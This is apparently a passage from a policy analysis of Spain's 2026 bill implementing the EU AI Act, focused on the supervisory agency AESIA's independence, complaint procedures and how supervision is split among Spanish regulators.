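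Under AEDAF's proposal, the tax authorities could withhold code, data or other details only if releasing them would harm the fight against fraud, and they would have to justify the secrecy in a public report. Taxpayers would receive a clear account of the logic and data behind a decision, while courts and supervisors could see the rest under confidentiality rules. This would protect the selection criteria while explaining to taxpayers the score they are contesting. A government that rejected the proposal would need to show that even this limited explanation helps people evade tax.

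### People who complain

Under article 9, any person or company that suspects a breach of the Act may complain, and AESIA must forward the complaint to the right supervisor within ten working days. But under article 9.3, filing a complaint does not make someone a party to any penalty case. For example, a rejected job applicant who reported a biased recruitment tool would have no automatic right to see the file, to propose evidence, or to appeal if the supervisor closed the case.

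In the preamble, the government says that complaints are a way to detect breaches and that the rule follows general administrative procedure. The rule also has a practical justification, since a widely used app could attract thousands of complaints, and a penalty case with thousands of parties might never finish. The supervisor must give reasons for closing a complaint.

The applicant may have another way to become a party. Spanish procedural law recognises as parties people whose rights or legitimate interests a decision may affect, and article 39.2 of the bill refers to affected people with that status. The applicant would have to show that the outcome could affect them personally, which is harder when the only possible result is a fine paid to the state. Giving directly affected people the right to learn the outcome and challenge a refusal to investigate would help them without making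 every complainant a party.

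## AESIA's powers and its independence from the government

Under the 2026 bill, AESIA would have run the complaints desk and supervised most commercial uses of AI. Its president is the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, a political appointee in the ministry that drafted the bill. The president's political role matters most for elections, where the AI Act sets a stricter standard of independence.

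### AESIA today

The official gazette published AESIA's statute, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), in September 2023, nine months before the EU adopted the AI Act. The statute makes AESIA a state agency with its own legal personality, assets and management, but places it under the ministry through the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and AI. The Secretary of State is automatically AESIA's president.

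The governing council has nine members: the president, the director, four officials from the parent ministry, one official each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert. The parent ministry has five of the nine votes even without the director's.

The council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal. The director must have experience in AI and may not hold another job, but the statute sets no fixed term and does not limit the grounds for dismissal. The director reports to the president and must run the agency according to the ministry's guidelines. Article 8 of the statute nevertheless grants AESIA "technical independence" and full autonomy in its work.

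One official's posts show how close AESIA and the Secretariat are. *Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial*, by Artero Muñoz, Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez and Mairal Medina, lists Ruiz de Toledo as both a member of AESIA's governing council and the Secretariat's deputy director-general for grants.

AESIA cannot yet fine anyone under the Act, so its work has been mostly guidance and preparation. It has published practical guides based on Spain's pilot test environment for AI firms, which the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) called a satisfactory experience when it presented the bill. The bill would repeal the decree governing the pilot and have AESIA set up the permanent test environment that the Act requires. Other supervisors could create their own test environments in their own fields.

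The bill does not set AESIA's staff or budget. Under the statute, the ministry pays AESIA's expenses until parliament approves a separate budget. The Act requires adequate resources. According to the August dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados, each state must report to the European Commission every two years on its authorities' money and staff. Those reports, if published, would show whether AESIA has enough inspectors for its proposed workload.

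AESIA also has two jobs that can conflict. *La gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial* (Jove Villares, 2025), a constitutional law professor's study of the 2025 draft, describes a double mandate to enforce the rules and to encourage the development of AI. Under its statute, AESIA must create a voluntary quality seal for AI systems, and the same department handles both certification and supervision. If a recruitment tool with AESIA's seal turned out to discriminate, that department would have to investigate a product it had endorsed. The government could reduce this conflict by separating the two tasks, which would not require a new law because it could amend the statute by decree.

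### How the bill divides supervision

Article 5 of the bill makes AESIA responsible for supervising four of the eight original prohibitions: harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or in education. AESIA would also supervise the labelling duties and most high-risk uses, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to public benefits. The table shows the main tasks the bill gives to other authorities.

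| Authority | Main tasks under the 2026 bill |
|---|---|
| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Bans on mass scraping of facial images and on sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data; most other biometric identification; migration, asylum and borders |
| CGPJ | Bans on predicting crime from profiling alone and on most live facial recognition by police; other police AI; AI in the courts |
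| Bank of Spain | Credit scoring by the financial institutions it supervises |
| CNMV (securities regulator) | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |

Existing product inspectors would keep their own sectors. If one told AESIA that it lacked the staff, money or technical means, AESIA would take over until the inspector reported that it had them. The bill sets no time limit on this arrangement.

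AESIA is also the default authority for anything the bill does not assign. For example, it would probably oversee credit scoring by a telephone company, because neither the Bank of Spain nor the CNMV supervises such a company and credit scoring is not on AESIA's own list.

According to the BOE (2026), the CGPJ asked in October 2024 to supervise AI systems that could affect the justice system, in order to protect judicial independence. That is a good reason for it to supervise the tools judges use, but a weaker one for it to supervise police software. Under the 2025 draft, as Jove Villares describes it, the AEPD would have enforced the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition, but the 2026 bill gives that job to the CGPJ.

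The government notes in the preamble, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, that the Act requires special independence in policing, borders and justice. The AEPD would also meet that condition and already supervises much of the personal data that police forces process. The argument for the CGPJ is that judges already authorise many intrusive police measures, and that the results of police software may become evidence in court.

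### From complaint to penalty

If a private academy monitored online exams with software that reads students' faces for signs of anxiety, a student could complain to AESIA's one-stop desk. AESIA would keep the case because emotion recognition in education is on the list of uses it supervises itself. If the complaint were about a bank's credit model, AESIA would have ten working days to pass it to the Bank of Spain.

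AESIA can then open preliminary inquiries to establish what happened and who is responsible. It can inspect the academy, demand information and send the software to a laboratory for testing. If the tests confirm a breach, the software's provider pays for the tests. The bill sets no deadline for these inquiries.

In an emergency, AESIA could have the software switched off, stop further sales or warn the public before it opens formal proceedings. Article 37 limits such measures to three months and also applies the conditions in Spain's general law on administrative procedure. Under that law, the measures would lapse unless AESIA opened proceedings within fifteen working days (about three weeks) and expressly decided whether to keep them.

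Once it opens proceedings, AESIA has eighteen months to decide on a serious or very serious infringement and nine months on a minor one. If it misses the deadline, the case lapses, but AESIA can start again within the five-year limit for very serious infringements, so the academy could still be penalised after a slow investigation. The student could wait more than two years for a result.

Because the practice is prohibited, AESIA could order the withdrawal, disconnection or prohibition of the software in addition to the fine. It would have to give reasons for finding that the system posed an unacceptable or serious risk to people. Article 30.2 allows this extra sanction only for prohibited practices and for infringements in which a system has caused a serious incident, so AESIA could not use it against an image generator merely because its output lacked a mark.

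AESIA would publish the penalty, and the academy could challenge it in court. The statute gives the director every function it does not assign to another body, so the director would probably sign the decision.

### Whether AESIA is independent enough for ordinary cases

Article 70 of the Act requires all national supervisors to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. It does not require a supervisor to be outside a ministry. The argument that AESIA falls short of this standard comes from comparing its statute with the Act, not from a named critic.

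The government can reply that product inspectors often work within ministries. Jove Villares explains that market surveillance authorities mainly check whether products meet required standards, while data protection authorities exist to guarantee a fundamental right. The insurance regulator in the table is part of the economy ministry. A minister also answers to parliament for an agency's failures, and a court can annul an unfair fine.

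Courts can review only the decisions AESIA takes. If a director dropped an investigation to avoid dismissal, there would be no fine to challenge, and the person who complained might have no right to appeal. The ministry also promotes the industry that AESIA supervises. It backs the language model ALIA, for example, so AESIA might have to investigate a product built with its own president's support.

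The November election makes the problem more immediate. When a new government appoints a Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, that person will become AESIA's president and can propose a new director at once. Ministries normally change policy after an election, but companies and complainants have reason to expect a supervisor to treat the same facts the same way under any government.

In a 2010 case against Germany, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the mere risk of political influence over data protection authorities was incompatible with the "complete independence" EU law required of them. Jove Villares argues that the court's reasoning also applies to the European AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. But Article 70 of the AI Act does not include the word "complete", so a court might accept a weaker guarantee for AESIA.

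The wording of the Act gives the government a reasonable defence for AESIA's role in labelling or recruitment cases. But the present arrangement is a poor safeguard of the agency's independence, because the statute would let the ministry remove a director who opened an awkward case. The Commission could test whether the arrangement complies with the Act by taking Spain to court, or a company could raise the question when appealing against a fine.

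### Why elections need a stricter standard

The government has a much weaker position on AI designed to influence votes. Under Article 74(8) of the Act, such systems must be supervised by either a data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU directive on police data. The same rule covers AI used in policing, border control and the courts.

The directive requires complete independence and forbids the authority's members to take instructions from anyone. The state must appoint them through a transparent procedure for at least four years, and can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. AESIA does not meet this standard because its president is a serving member of the administration, and its director has neither a fixed term nor protection against dismissal.

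The 2025 draft made the Central Electoral Board the supervisor. Most of the board's members are Supreme Court judges chosen by lot, so no government can pick a majority. The 2026 bill gives that role to AESIA instead, and its preamble does not explain why. The reason is probably expertise, since inspecting a program that targets voters takes technical staff, and the board mostly applies electoral law.

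The government seems to have recognised the difficulty. Under the eighth final provision, AESIA would take on election systems only when the law reforming the agency took effect. This delay would prevent an open breach of Article 74(8), but Article 5 does not give election systems to any other authority, so until then either nobody would supervise them or AESIA would, as the default authority. If AESIA did, an agency led by a member of the administration could investigate an opposition party's campaign software.

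A new bill could return supervision of election systems to the board and have AESIA provide technical help. Article 5.14 already allows AESIA to assist other supervisors under a formal agreement. The board might also need changes, because its members are replaced after each general election and may serve less than the four years the directive requires.

### What the promised reform would require

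The bill's second additional provision would require a future law or decree to make AESIA much more independent. The agency would have full independence in its organisation and work, and no public or private body could give it instructions. The law or decree would also have to provide a transparent appointment procedure, fixed terms, a closed list of grounds for dismissal and sufficient resources. These guarantees would correct most of the faults in the present statute.

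But the provision requires the government only to start the reform within six months. The preamble describes six months as the deadline for completing it, though the provision prevails where the two conflict. The government could comply by approving a first draft and then let the work stall, because the bill sets no date for finishing and no consequence for delay.

The provision also does not specify what kind of body AESIA would become. It refers to article 84 of the general statute on public administration, which lists several types, including state agencies, like AESIA today, and independent administrative authorities, like the AEPD. Spanish law requires an act of parliament or a decree-law to create an independent administrative authority. If the government chose that form, AESIA's powers over elections would depend on a second vote in Congress.

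There is a case for doing the work in two stages. Redesigning an agency involves staff, contracts and property, so waiting for a full redesign would have delayed the fines. But the basic protections need only a few lines. A new bill could remove the Secretary of State from the presidency, give the director a fixed term, limit the grounds for dismissal and ban instructions in individual cases. Those rules would apply as soon as the law took effect, and the rest of the reform could follow.

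### Specialist supervisors and the risk of overlap

Another of the government's arguments for specialist supervisors, according to La Moncloa, is that Spain does not need to build a new network. Jove Villares agrees that specialisation is a suitable strategy, but warns that avoiding overlaps and contradictory decisions will take a great deal of coordination.

He gives the example of a system that satisfies AESIA under the AI Act but the AEPD then stops because it uses personal data unlawfully. Both decisions could be correct, as the two authorities apply different laws. He finds the same risk of conflict in rules on training data, transparency, human oversight and impact assessments. For instance, AESIA might ask a company for more varied data to reduce bias while the AEPD asks it to collect less.

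Biometric tools would have the most supervisors. If a company sold a face-analysis program that could identify people and infer their emotions, then in a shopping centre the AEPD would supervise the first function and AESIA the second. The CGPJ would supervise both if the police used the program, and the AEPD would supervise both at a border. Article 33 bars a second punishment for the same conduct on the same legal ground, but a breach of data protection law is a different ground, so the company could face two fines. The supervisor that acted second would have to take the earlier fine into account.

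The bill fixes some of the problems Jove Villares found in the draft. He suggested a single channel for complaints, and the bill creates one for the AI Act. He also criticised the draft for creating a joint commission of supervisors without specifying its functions. The bill makes the commission a forum for exchanging information and good practice, with AESIA as its chair and secretariat. The AEPD's report on the proposed law lists coordination through this commission among the law's aims.

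The commission's decisions do not bind the CGPJ or independent administrative authorities such as the AEPD and the CNMV. It can only encourage the remaining supervisors to adopt common criteria by consensus. AESIA could not settle a disagreement with the AEPD, although La Moncloa calls it the referee (*árbitro*) of the system. AESIA would have to request the AEPD's opinion before making a decision that affected data protection, but it would not have to follow that opinion.

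Giving the commission binding powers would not be a good solution, because EU law forbids outside bodies from instructing a data protection authority. It would be especially hard to justify while a Secretary of State headed the agency that chaired the commission.

Regional governments have a different complaint. According to Jove Villares, the draft left them almost no role unless they had or created a data protection authority, although he accepted that efficiency was a good reason to divide responsibilities by subject. The 2026 bill keeps that approach and gives regional supervisors a place on the joint commission. A region without a data protection authority would still have no supervisor of its own for the AI used in its schools and hospitals.

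Naming a lead authority whenever several supervisors are responsible for the same product would be a practical improvement. The lead authority would collect the documents once and set a common timetable, but each supervisor would still make its own decision. The company that sold the face-analysis program would then prepare one file, and the AEPD and the CGPJ could still disagree with AESIA.
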